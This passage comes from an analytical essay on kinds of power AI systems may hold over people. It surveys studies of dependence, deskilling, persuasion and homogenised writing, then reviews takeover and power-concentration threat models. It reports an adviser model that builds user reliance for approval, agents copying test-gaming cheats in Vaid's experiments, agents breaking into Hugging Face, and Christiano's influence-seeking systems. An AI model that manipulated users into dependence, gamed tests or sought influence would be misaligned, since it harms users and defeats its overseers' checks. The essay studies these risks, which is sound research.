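next reliance = (1 − δ) × current reliance + η × (1 − current reliance).

Here η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, for example by flattery, and δ is how fast that reliance fades. The last term shrinks as reliance grows because a person who already follows most of the advice has little independence left to give up.

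Suppose δ is 0.05, η is 0.10 and the person starts by following a tenth of the advice. After one round, reliance is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185. After ten rounds it is about 0.56, and it then levels off near η/(η + δ), or 0.67, where each round's gain equals its loss from fading. If reliance never faded, it would approach 1.

Oberman then asks when an adviser that seeks approval would choose to build reliance. In each round, the adviser can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more dependent. The second option lowers approval now but raises it later, because people who rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher.

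In Oberman's example, the dependence-building answer costs 0.10 of approval and adds 0.01 to reliance, starting from zero, and reliance doesn't fade. Each 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round therefore earns

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

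which is less than the cost. With a sixteenth round, the sum rises to about 0.102 and the investment pays. The best policy for the adviser thus changes between 15 and 16 rounds, although the model and its goal stay the same. If the sessions never ended, it would build reliance for 64 rounds and stop at about 0.47.

The exact threshold depends on invented numbers, but the example shows that tests of single answers or short conversations can miss a behaviour that becomes worthwhile only in a long relationship. Wiping the adviser's influence every 15 rounds would remove the incentive in this example. A fixed limit on reliance would instead restrict how much more control the person could lose. Neither measure would undo harm that earlier advice had caused.

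Oberman's model is still not one of structural power. It covers only the first two faces of power and assumes that the person's ability to act alone never declines, so someone who stopped listening to the adviser would be as competent as on the first day. The test is to imagine that the relation ends tomorrow. Here the person would be the same actor as before, so the power works through interaction. It would become structural if the person lost the skill needed to act alone. Oberman calls this loss "atrophy" and leaves it out of the model, noting that neither safeguard would prevent it.

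The omission matters even in Oberman's example of a driver who follows an assistant's directions for a year and can then no longer work out the route alone. Oberman attributes the loss to the habit of not overruling the assistant. But a driver who only had that habit could drop it when the assistant failed, while a driver who had never learned the streets could not find the way.

### Lost skill and what users report

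The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

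Students can also fail to gain a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, let Turkish secondary-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. Students who had used an ordinary chat version scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without GPT-4, than students who had never had access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this, so the harm depends on how the developer or the school sets up the tool.

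Both studies measure what people can do without the AI, which is the right quantity for assessing structural power, but neither shows that the relation lasts. The doctors might recover after a month of unaided work, and the students could still learn the material. The case for structural power would be stronger if a whole profession lost the skill, because nobody would be left to teach it.

Users often feel that AI makes them more capable. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. Participants credited chatbots with better emails, clearer thinking and even a pay rise. Many also worried about losing abilities. One American caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Several of the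 researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot, but they report these worries openly and warn that users who feel more capable may not be.

Errors did little to reduce chatbot use among the people Beacock and colleagues recruited. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting, after repeated assurances that the work was nearly done. She made the slides herself and kept using it. A medical student said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any. If such people are typical, bad advice does little to reduce reliance. But the study recruited people who used chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a serious error was unlikely to take part.

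People with unstable lives reported the largest gains from chatbots and used them for the most sensitive matters. One woman who had lost a parent, juggled several jobs and felt cut off from her friends called her chatbot a trainer, a nutritionist and an adviser. She may have been better off, but she also had fewer people to turn to if the advice turned bad or the service closed, which is the inequality that structural power concerns.

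*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these were more common in personal matters such as relationships, and they became more frequent over time. In some severe cases, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative and the user apparently sent it word for word. At such rates, an assistant that holds 100 million conversations a day could produce tens of thousands of severe cases daily.

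*Who's in Charge?* measures the potential for harm in a conversation, but provides little evidence of whether a user became less able to decide alone. Many of its cases, such as those involving flattery or false beliefs, belong under compulsory power. A person who has an assistant write every difficult message for years would be a structural case, but showing this would require a record of the person over those years rather than of a single conversation.

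The study also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This casts doubt on Oberman's remedy of short sessions, which works in the model because building reliance lowers the adviser's approval at first. If building reliance doesn't lower approval, or is popular from the start, the adviser benefits from it in any session longer than one round. The ratings don't prove this, because users may have liked those conversations for other reasons.

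### When users lose a model they rely on

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The protest is good evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o, and it shows that they had some leverage over OpenAI while enough of them cared. But it does little to show that the model held power over them. People liked its warm style, but OpenAI decided when the model would disappear, when it would return and who would have to pay for it. For most users this was only dependence on a supplier, which is institutional power.

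A few people may have come to manage grief or panic only with GPT-4o's help. They would have lost part of an ability when the model went, and for them the relation would be structural. A researcher can't tell from angry posts whether someone depended on the old model in this way or simply preferred it, and would need to know how each person coped before using it and some months after it was gone.

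## Shaping of meanings and the evidence for it

Someone who talked to GPT-4o every day about a family quarrel may also have picked up its vocabulary. Suppose the model described every argument with a sister as a question of "boundaries", and the person's friends, who use chatbots too, began to describe their own families that way. They may all find it harder to see a quarrel as a neglected duty, or as something that will pass by itself, because nobody they know talks about quarrels in those terms any more. This would be productive power, even though nobody had deceived them or taken a skill from them.

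Researchers have measured AI persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people. They have measured changes in shared meanings much less, so people may be tempted to treat the persuasion results as evidence of those changes.

### Persuasion, public opinion and categories

The benefits assistant could persuade one caseworker that a particular claimant is fit to work, or steer the opinions of thousands of caseworkers until most thought benefits were too generous. It could also get them to divide claimants into "low-readiness" and "high-readiness". Caseworkers who disagree about how generous benefits should be would then use the same labels, and would argue about what "low-readiness" people deserve.

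Only the new label is clearly productive power. Persuading caseworkers in private conversations, whether one of them or thousands, is at most compulsory power.

Steering opinion comes close to productive power when people start to pass the opinion on to each other, when it concerns what kind of person somebody is, or when persuasion on one issue changes how someone judges unrelated issues. Suppose caseworkers have picked up a label from an AI assistant, and then all the AI conversations stop. If they keep using the label and teach it to new colleagues, it has become a shared category. If each of them slowly returns to an earlier opinion, the assistant had only persuaded them.

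### How a model's wording could spread

A language model that answers an open question has to choose how to frame the answer. If someone asks why a neighbour is out of work, the answer may be about skills, health, local employers or motivation, and each suggests a different kind of person. One answer matters little, but if a model usually starts with skills, millions of people who ask similar questions get that framing by default, and most of them never see the alternatives.

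Models also standardise wording when people use them to edit. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, note that in 2023 a major machine-learning conference banned text written entirely by language models but allowed authors to polish their own text with them. They think this policy wrongly treats wording as harmless. They draw on the linguist Uwe Poerksen, who described "plastic words" such as "development" and "communication". These words keep the authority of science in everyday speech after losing their precise scientific meaning, and officials can use them to justify almost any plan. Chaudhary and Penn expect language models to spread such words further, but they argue from theory and don't measure whether this has happened.

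AI answers can also replace a variety of sources. A person who reads about a strike in three newspapers may see it described as a dispute, a disruption and a struggle for fair pay, while a chatbot summary may use only one of these descriptions. So far this affects a minority of news readers. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week.

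Finally, a model's output can become part of the text from which people and later models learn. Suppose 60% of articles call people without work "jobseekers" and 40% call them "unemployed". A model that always picks the commoner term will write "jobseekers" every time. If a third of next year's articles come from the model and the rest keep the old proportions, the share of "jobseekers" becomes

2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 100% ≈ 73%.

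If human writers then adopt the new proportions and the process repeats, the share rises to about 82% after two years and 88% after three. A model that used each term as often as people do would leave the shares unchanged. The loop therefore depends on both a model that exaggerates what is already common and people who copy it.

Training experiments have reproduced the models' part of this loop. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of its predecessor, and found that rare content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models did not deteriorate in this way when the original human data stayed in the training set alongside the new output. Developers usually keep old data, so a complete collapse is unlikely. Both results are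 compatible with a gradual drift in favoured wording, but neither team studied whether people's usage changes too.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest persuasion study. It had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average condition moved them 9.4 points compared with a control group. Among people contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

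The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with information. The effect was 10.6 points when they were told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the instruction to use information also made the models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with that instruction and 78% of the time without it. The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

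The same emphasis on quantity appears in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with 56 elite human debaters. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

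People can also act differently without changing their minds much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models encouraged people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the model to supply information changed attitudes most but was the least effective way to get people to sign. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so it is better described as mobilising supporters than as changing people's beliefs or their understanding of the issue.

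One of the eight strategies in the second petition experiment was identity labelling, which generally means appealing to someone as a certain kind of person, such as a defender of animals. All eight strategies increased signing. Identity labelling is the closest to productive power because it offers people a category for themselves. But a label used once in a seven-minute conversation would become a shared category only if participants kept using it afterwards and other people recognised it.

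### Conspiracy theories and the part played by accuracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) examined the role of accuracy more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of claims rated false in fact-checking when the model argued for the theory. Every model was allowed to lie except the one told to be accurate.

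| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

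GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when its instructions were to raise it. Truth therefore had no consistent advantage unless the developer or the instructions gave it one. Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief a little by selecting true but suggestive facts. A rule about false statements would not cover this kind of selective emphasis.

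The beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, a correction straight after the conversation lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is reassuring about a single session, but in ordinary life people may not receive a correction.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to draft a social media post before and after the conversation. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory, the share rose by less than nine points, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. Participants seem to have been more reluctant to repeat a conspiracy theory than to entertain it. Although these were only mock posts, they are more relevant to productive power than the belief scores are, because a belief that people keep to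 themselves can't become a shared norm.

Another experiment tested whether a conversation affects how people interpret later events. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 Americans with conspiratorial views in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a conversation on another subject, a conversation with a model that argued against their theories reduced belief by about seven points in both groups. In the Trump case, almost nothing was known about the gunman, and the model relied more than usual on urging caution while facts were scarce.

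Two months later, after a second gunman threatened Trump, people who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. The results of the follow-up to the Kirk experiment were less clear. The conversation made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, but general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower a month afterwards.

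These carry-over effects are the best hint in the persuasion research that AI can change how people interpret events, not just their opinion of one event. The effects are small and inconsistent, and they concern individuals. Most of the other results are changes in how much participants agreed with statements the researchers had written. Someone whose support for an immigration policy rises from 40 to 50 may still mean the same thing by "immigrant".

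### Writing and speaking like a model

Writing with a model could affect meanings more directly, because the model supplies the words. Chaudhary and Penn worry that suggestions trained on a user's own style may feel like the user's own thoughts. They discuss *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those participants' posts, and their answers to a later survey, shifted towards that side.

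This shows that slanted suggestions can influence opinions without open argument. It doesn't show a change in meaning, because the question and its terms stayed the same. If the writers didn't realise that the assistant was slanted, the influence fits compulsory power better. It would be closer to productive power if a widely used assistant kept the same slant for years and people came to see its phrasing as the neutral way to discuss the subject.

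In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser studied variety across many writers by letting some of them use GPT-4's ideas for very short stories. Judges rated those stories as more creative than the ones written without GPT-4's ideas, but the stories also resembled one another more. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the writers would have had fewer ideas the next day without GPT-4.

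In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, were more alike than essays they wrote alone. An older model without this training did not have this effect. The extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied, while the passages people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This is evidence against a quick change in how people think, at least within one essay. The difference between the two models also suggests that developers' training choices affect how much a model narrows expression.

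The most relevant study on the shaping of meanings is *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects tied to their cultures, such as food and festivals. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles, in both content and phrasing. If an assistant's suggestions default to American descriptions, Indian writers have to do extra work to describe a festival as people at home would. This is close to productive power because it affects what counts as an ordinary description. But the experiment measured the participants' writing, and a writer who accepts a suggestion may still understand the festival as before.

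*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", also became more common in transcripts of academic talks on YouTube after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT had edited, without adopting the words in their own speech. Even if they had adopted them, a similar rise in a word such as "low-readiness" would matter much more, because "delve" doesn't divide people into groups or change what anyone can ask for.

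### The same question in another language or frame

If models give different default answers to different groups, they could reinforce different understandings of the same event. Chupilkin tested this by asking three models to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half pro-Russian and half pro-Ukrainian, in 112 languages. Each model rated each statement ten times in each language, which produced 67,200 answers. Chupilkin then calculated a score from −100 to 100 by subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones.

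The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance, on which negative values favour Ukraine, was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. When Chupilkin matched languages to countries, those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to their economies, with a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors. The balance was also related to public opinion of Russia and votes at the United Nations in the expected direction, but more weakly.

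One possible explanation is that governments spread their accounts of the war in many languages, and those accounts enter the training text. Chupilkin cites research showing that Chinese state-coordinated media appears in training data and that further training on it can shift a model's answers. If this explains the pattern, those governments are among those who hold the power. But Chupilkin didn't trace these accounts through the training data, and ordinary differences between countries' newspapers could produce the same pattern. Some of the variation may also reflect poor comprehension of some languages, since the weakest lean, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written material online.

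In another set of tests, models decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the effect of language differs between models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that, across two of its scenarios, three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 English runs and 5 times in 180 Japanese runs. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may give more space to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which would be a real difference in meaning, but launch counts can't confirm this.

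*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), a study of the dispute over Greenland, was meant to provide similar evidence but provides none about the effect of language. Adl and Williams planned to have eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in English, Danish and Mandarin. However, they could not confirm that a real model had played any of the 1,043 Danish and Mandarin games, most of which came from a program that stood in for the models. They base their main conclusions on the English games alone.

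Those games do show how framing affects a model's judgement. Models chose escalating actions, such as military threats or economic pressure, 10.7% of the time in the basic scenario, 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change which actions the model treats as appropriate. A ministry that used such a system for advice could receive more aggressive recommendations because of how an official described the dispute.

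Chupilkin's study and the nuclear and Greenland tests measured models, not the people who read their answers. To show productive power, researchers would also have to find that speakers of different languages who rely on chatbots come to understand the war or the dispute differently, and carry that understanding into conversations with other people.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Shared norms might also form among AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

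When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

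Vaid interprets acceptance as a sign of what the group tolerates, by analogy with research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the label on an identical cheat. In one, adding a single line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents also worked much better before acceptance than after it. Despite a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

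Much of the behaviour, however, looks like ordinary imitation. The cheat supplied working code for a test that no honest solution could pass, and many agents used it even when nobody approved of it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. The networks had no "accepted" labels, so the figures of 44% and 2% are evidence that cheating spreads, but not that approval causes the spread.

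A sentence in the instructions also had a large effect on agents working alone. When they read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents who read the sentence can't have been imitating anyone or following a group norm. They probably took it as permission from whoever had set the task.

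A norm should also outlast the example that started it. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, versus 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. That is hard to reconcile with a settled norm of cheating, although the second problem may also have been harder to cheat on.

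Permission and imitation therefore explain the results better than norm formation does. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if agents taught cheating to newcomers or objected when a teammate refused to cheat. Most of the enforcement Vaid observed was against cheating, since honest agents' warnings in the networks kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. The findings also depend on the model. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

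These explanations are even harder to separate outside an experiment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had shared ideas on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that bad behaviour seemed to spread through the group, but that agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have given them methods and excuses for something they were inclined to do anyway.

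### Can anyone test a claim about productive power?

Productive power can seem impossible to test. It has no single source to remove, and people who share a language share many of its categories, so there may be no unaffected group for comparison. A determined theorist can also treat any result as confirmation, by arguing that the label "low-readiness" shaped the claimants who accept it and determined what the others had to resist.

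These objections succeed against the general claim that AI shapes how people think. They are much weaker against a claim that names a category, a model, a population and a period. Suppose someone claims that the benefits assistant's label has changed how a region treats its claimants. Several observations would count against this:

- The label was spreading just as fast before the agencies installed the assistant.
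- Agencies that had neither the assistant nor contact with agencies using it adopted the label just as quickly.
- Caseworkers use the word but make the same decisions on the same files as caseworkers who have never heard it.
- Claimants who know the label ask about retraining as often as similar claimants who don't.
- People stop using the label within weeks once the assistant stops supplying it.

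No single observation would settle whether the claim is true. If the first two observations held, the label might still have changed decisions, but the assistant would not be the cause. If people stopped using the label as soon as the assistant did, the assistant might have had a strong influence for a time without creating a lasting category. If a theorist would accept none of these findings as evidence against the claim, then evidence can't support the claim either, and it should not count as a demonstrated threat.

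The existing studies have each done part of this work. Yakura and colleagues checked when usage changed, but not whether anyone made different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues compared writers with and without suggestions, but only while they were writing. None of these studies traced a category from a model's answer to a user, then to people who had never used the model, and finally to a decision that affected somebody.

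Even then, researchers couldn't measure some effects. If every popular model adopts the same description of a group at about the same time, they may find no comparable people who haven't encountered it. Asking people what they want also doesn't reveal what they would have wanted if they had grown up with other categories. Missing ideas are hard to count too, because text from before 2022 can show which descriptions people have since dropped but not which new ones they would have invented without the models.

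## Which kinds of power current threat models describe

Developers and regulators largely base their choice of tests on their threat models. If a threat model leaves out the spread of a label such as "low-readiness", nobody is likely to run the slow and expensive study that could detect it. The procedure for sorting single cases also works on threat models, but the sorter also separates the kinds of power a threat model describes from those it assumes, and notes the step where one kind turns into another.

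### Losing control to AI systems

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tells two stories, which need separate entries. In the first, AI makes it much easier to pursue measurable goals. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure how safe people are, so it may become very good at reducing reports. Companies and governments also pursue what they can measure in place of what people want, and for a while most people seem better off. Over time, the measures match what people want less and less, and people gradually lose the ability to correct them. This power is institutional, because it works through targets and procedures that nobody designed to harm anyone. It becomes structural once people understand their own institutions too poorly to run them. Christiano covers that loss in a few lines.

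In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so increases their influence. People hand them more and more work. Eventually a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, causes many automated systems to fail at the same time, and people can't regain control. The systems' institutional power, which came from people's dependence on them, becomes compulsory power during the crisis.

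*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a related worry as six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
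3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith first put the chance of all six premises being true at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Premises 4 and 5 describe compulsory power held by many AI systems together. Premise 2 involves institutional power, though it doesn't use the term, because organisations with strong reasons to use these systems will come to depend on them, which gives the systems access to money, computers and decisions. Premise 5 needs the closest inspection, because people can recover even from a trillion dollars of damage unless something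 has also removed their ability to do so.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it means for AI systems to gain power and for humans to lose it, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. AI systems can gain power without humans losing it. For example, a hospital's AI system might become able to do far more than before while doctors and patients also gained options.

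*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers misaligned systems and human misuse, which mostly involve compulsory power, as well as careless organisations and competitive pressure. It also describes a slower route, in which people transfer important decisions to AI, their influence erodes, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't prove disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the system. This slower route runs from institutional to structural power, but they mostly write about lost "agency" in general and don't identify the two positions involved.

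### Harm without a culprit

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both categories direct attention to the person or machine closest to the harm. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for cases where a technology changes the incentives around it. For instance, better sensors and data analysis might make it easier to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would then have a reason to act early in a crisis, even though nobody had misused AI and nothing had malfunctioned.

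Although this threat is called structural, it mainly involves institutional power in Barnett and Duvall's scheme. The rival governments exist before the new sensors arrive, and a competition that neither controls puts pressure on them. Anyone who searches threat models for the word "structural" will therefore overestimate how often they cover structural power.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, comes closer to describing structural power. It groups eight risks under three headings. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy. The discussion of autonomy includes evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking,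 and losing that kind of ability can make one position dependent on another. The labour-market risk is structural only where workers lose leverage, and job losses alone don't show that they have.

### From a lead in AI to entrenched power

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, is about people who use AI to gain power, and it covers more kinds of power than any of the other threat models. In their definition, AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. Stead and Hobbs note that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, though these figures show only who has the means to gain power this way.

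An invented country can illustrate the sequence.

1. **A lead.** One developer's model is much better than its rivals. Nobody has lost anything, so there is no power over others to record.
2. **Dependence.** The tax office, the courts and most banks build their work around the model. They could leave, but only after two expensive years. This is institutional power.
3. **An ultimatum.** Parliament plans to require outside audits, and the developer warns that it will withdraw its service if the bill passes. This is compulsory power.
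4. **Lost ability.** Experienced officials retire and their successors learn only to approve the model's output. After ten years, no one could run the tax office without it. The power is now structural as well.
5. **A new common sense.** Newspapers, schools and the officials themselves treat administration by people as something from the past, like hand-copied books. Proposals to restore it sound eccentric even to those who would benefit. This is productive power.

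The steps could come in another order, and any of them might not happen. For instance, a developer might never issue an ultimatum because ministers drop bills they expect it to dislike.

The ultimatum would make the news, but a law against such threats would leave the country just as dependent. Parliament's best opportunity to reduce that dependence comes during the second step, when it could still pay a second supplier or keep some offices running without the model. By the fourth step, no one else could take over the work, even if the government won the argument over audits. A threat model that describes only the ultimatum would therefore draw attention to the problem too late.

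Stead and Hobbs cover the first four steps fairly directly, with sections on dependence, dictated terms and "human redundancy". The fifth is borderline. They include control over what a population knows and believes, but much of this is censorship and disinformation by an identifiable actor. They also consider that AI systems could preserve values a society would otherwise have abandoned. That would be productive power only if people came to share those values and pass them on.

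### Persuasion in company and EU frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they will test for and describe what they will do if a model has them. An early version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

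OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with persuasion through rules on political use, investigations of misuse, and support for laws on labelling the origin of content.

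Regulation then brought the subject back. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets the Code and a Californian law. The framework includes harmful manipulation, defined as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through election interference. It sets three levels of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

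That argument is partly convincing. An influence campaign may use thousands of accounts and depend on who sees the messages, and a test of one model in one conversation would miss both. But a developer's monitoring covers only its own service. It can't show whether people repeat what they have read or change how they treat one another.

OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the older framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it promised to revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) assesses the same three categories.

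Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The latest version it lists is 3.1, from April 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause harm on a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself, so very costly security around such a model would not be justified. Even so, it recommends the same security level for manipulation as for cyberattacks and weapons.

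Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, has no threshold for persuasion. The policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries. An earlier version mentioned highly persuasive models but did not cover them because Anthropic thought the capability was too poorly understood. The sabotage threat concerns systems that people already rely on heavily, so it presupposes institutional power.

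### What the table shows

The table combines OpenAI's two documents in one row. "Assumed" means that the threat depends on this kind of power but the threat model doesn't describe it as power.

| Threat model | Holder | Kinds described | Kinds assumed | Where one kind turns into another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first story | None named | Institutional | Structural | People no longer understand their institutions |
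| Christiano, second story | AI systems | Institutional, compulsory | Structural | A shock turns dependence into loss of control |
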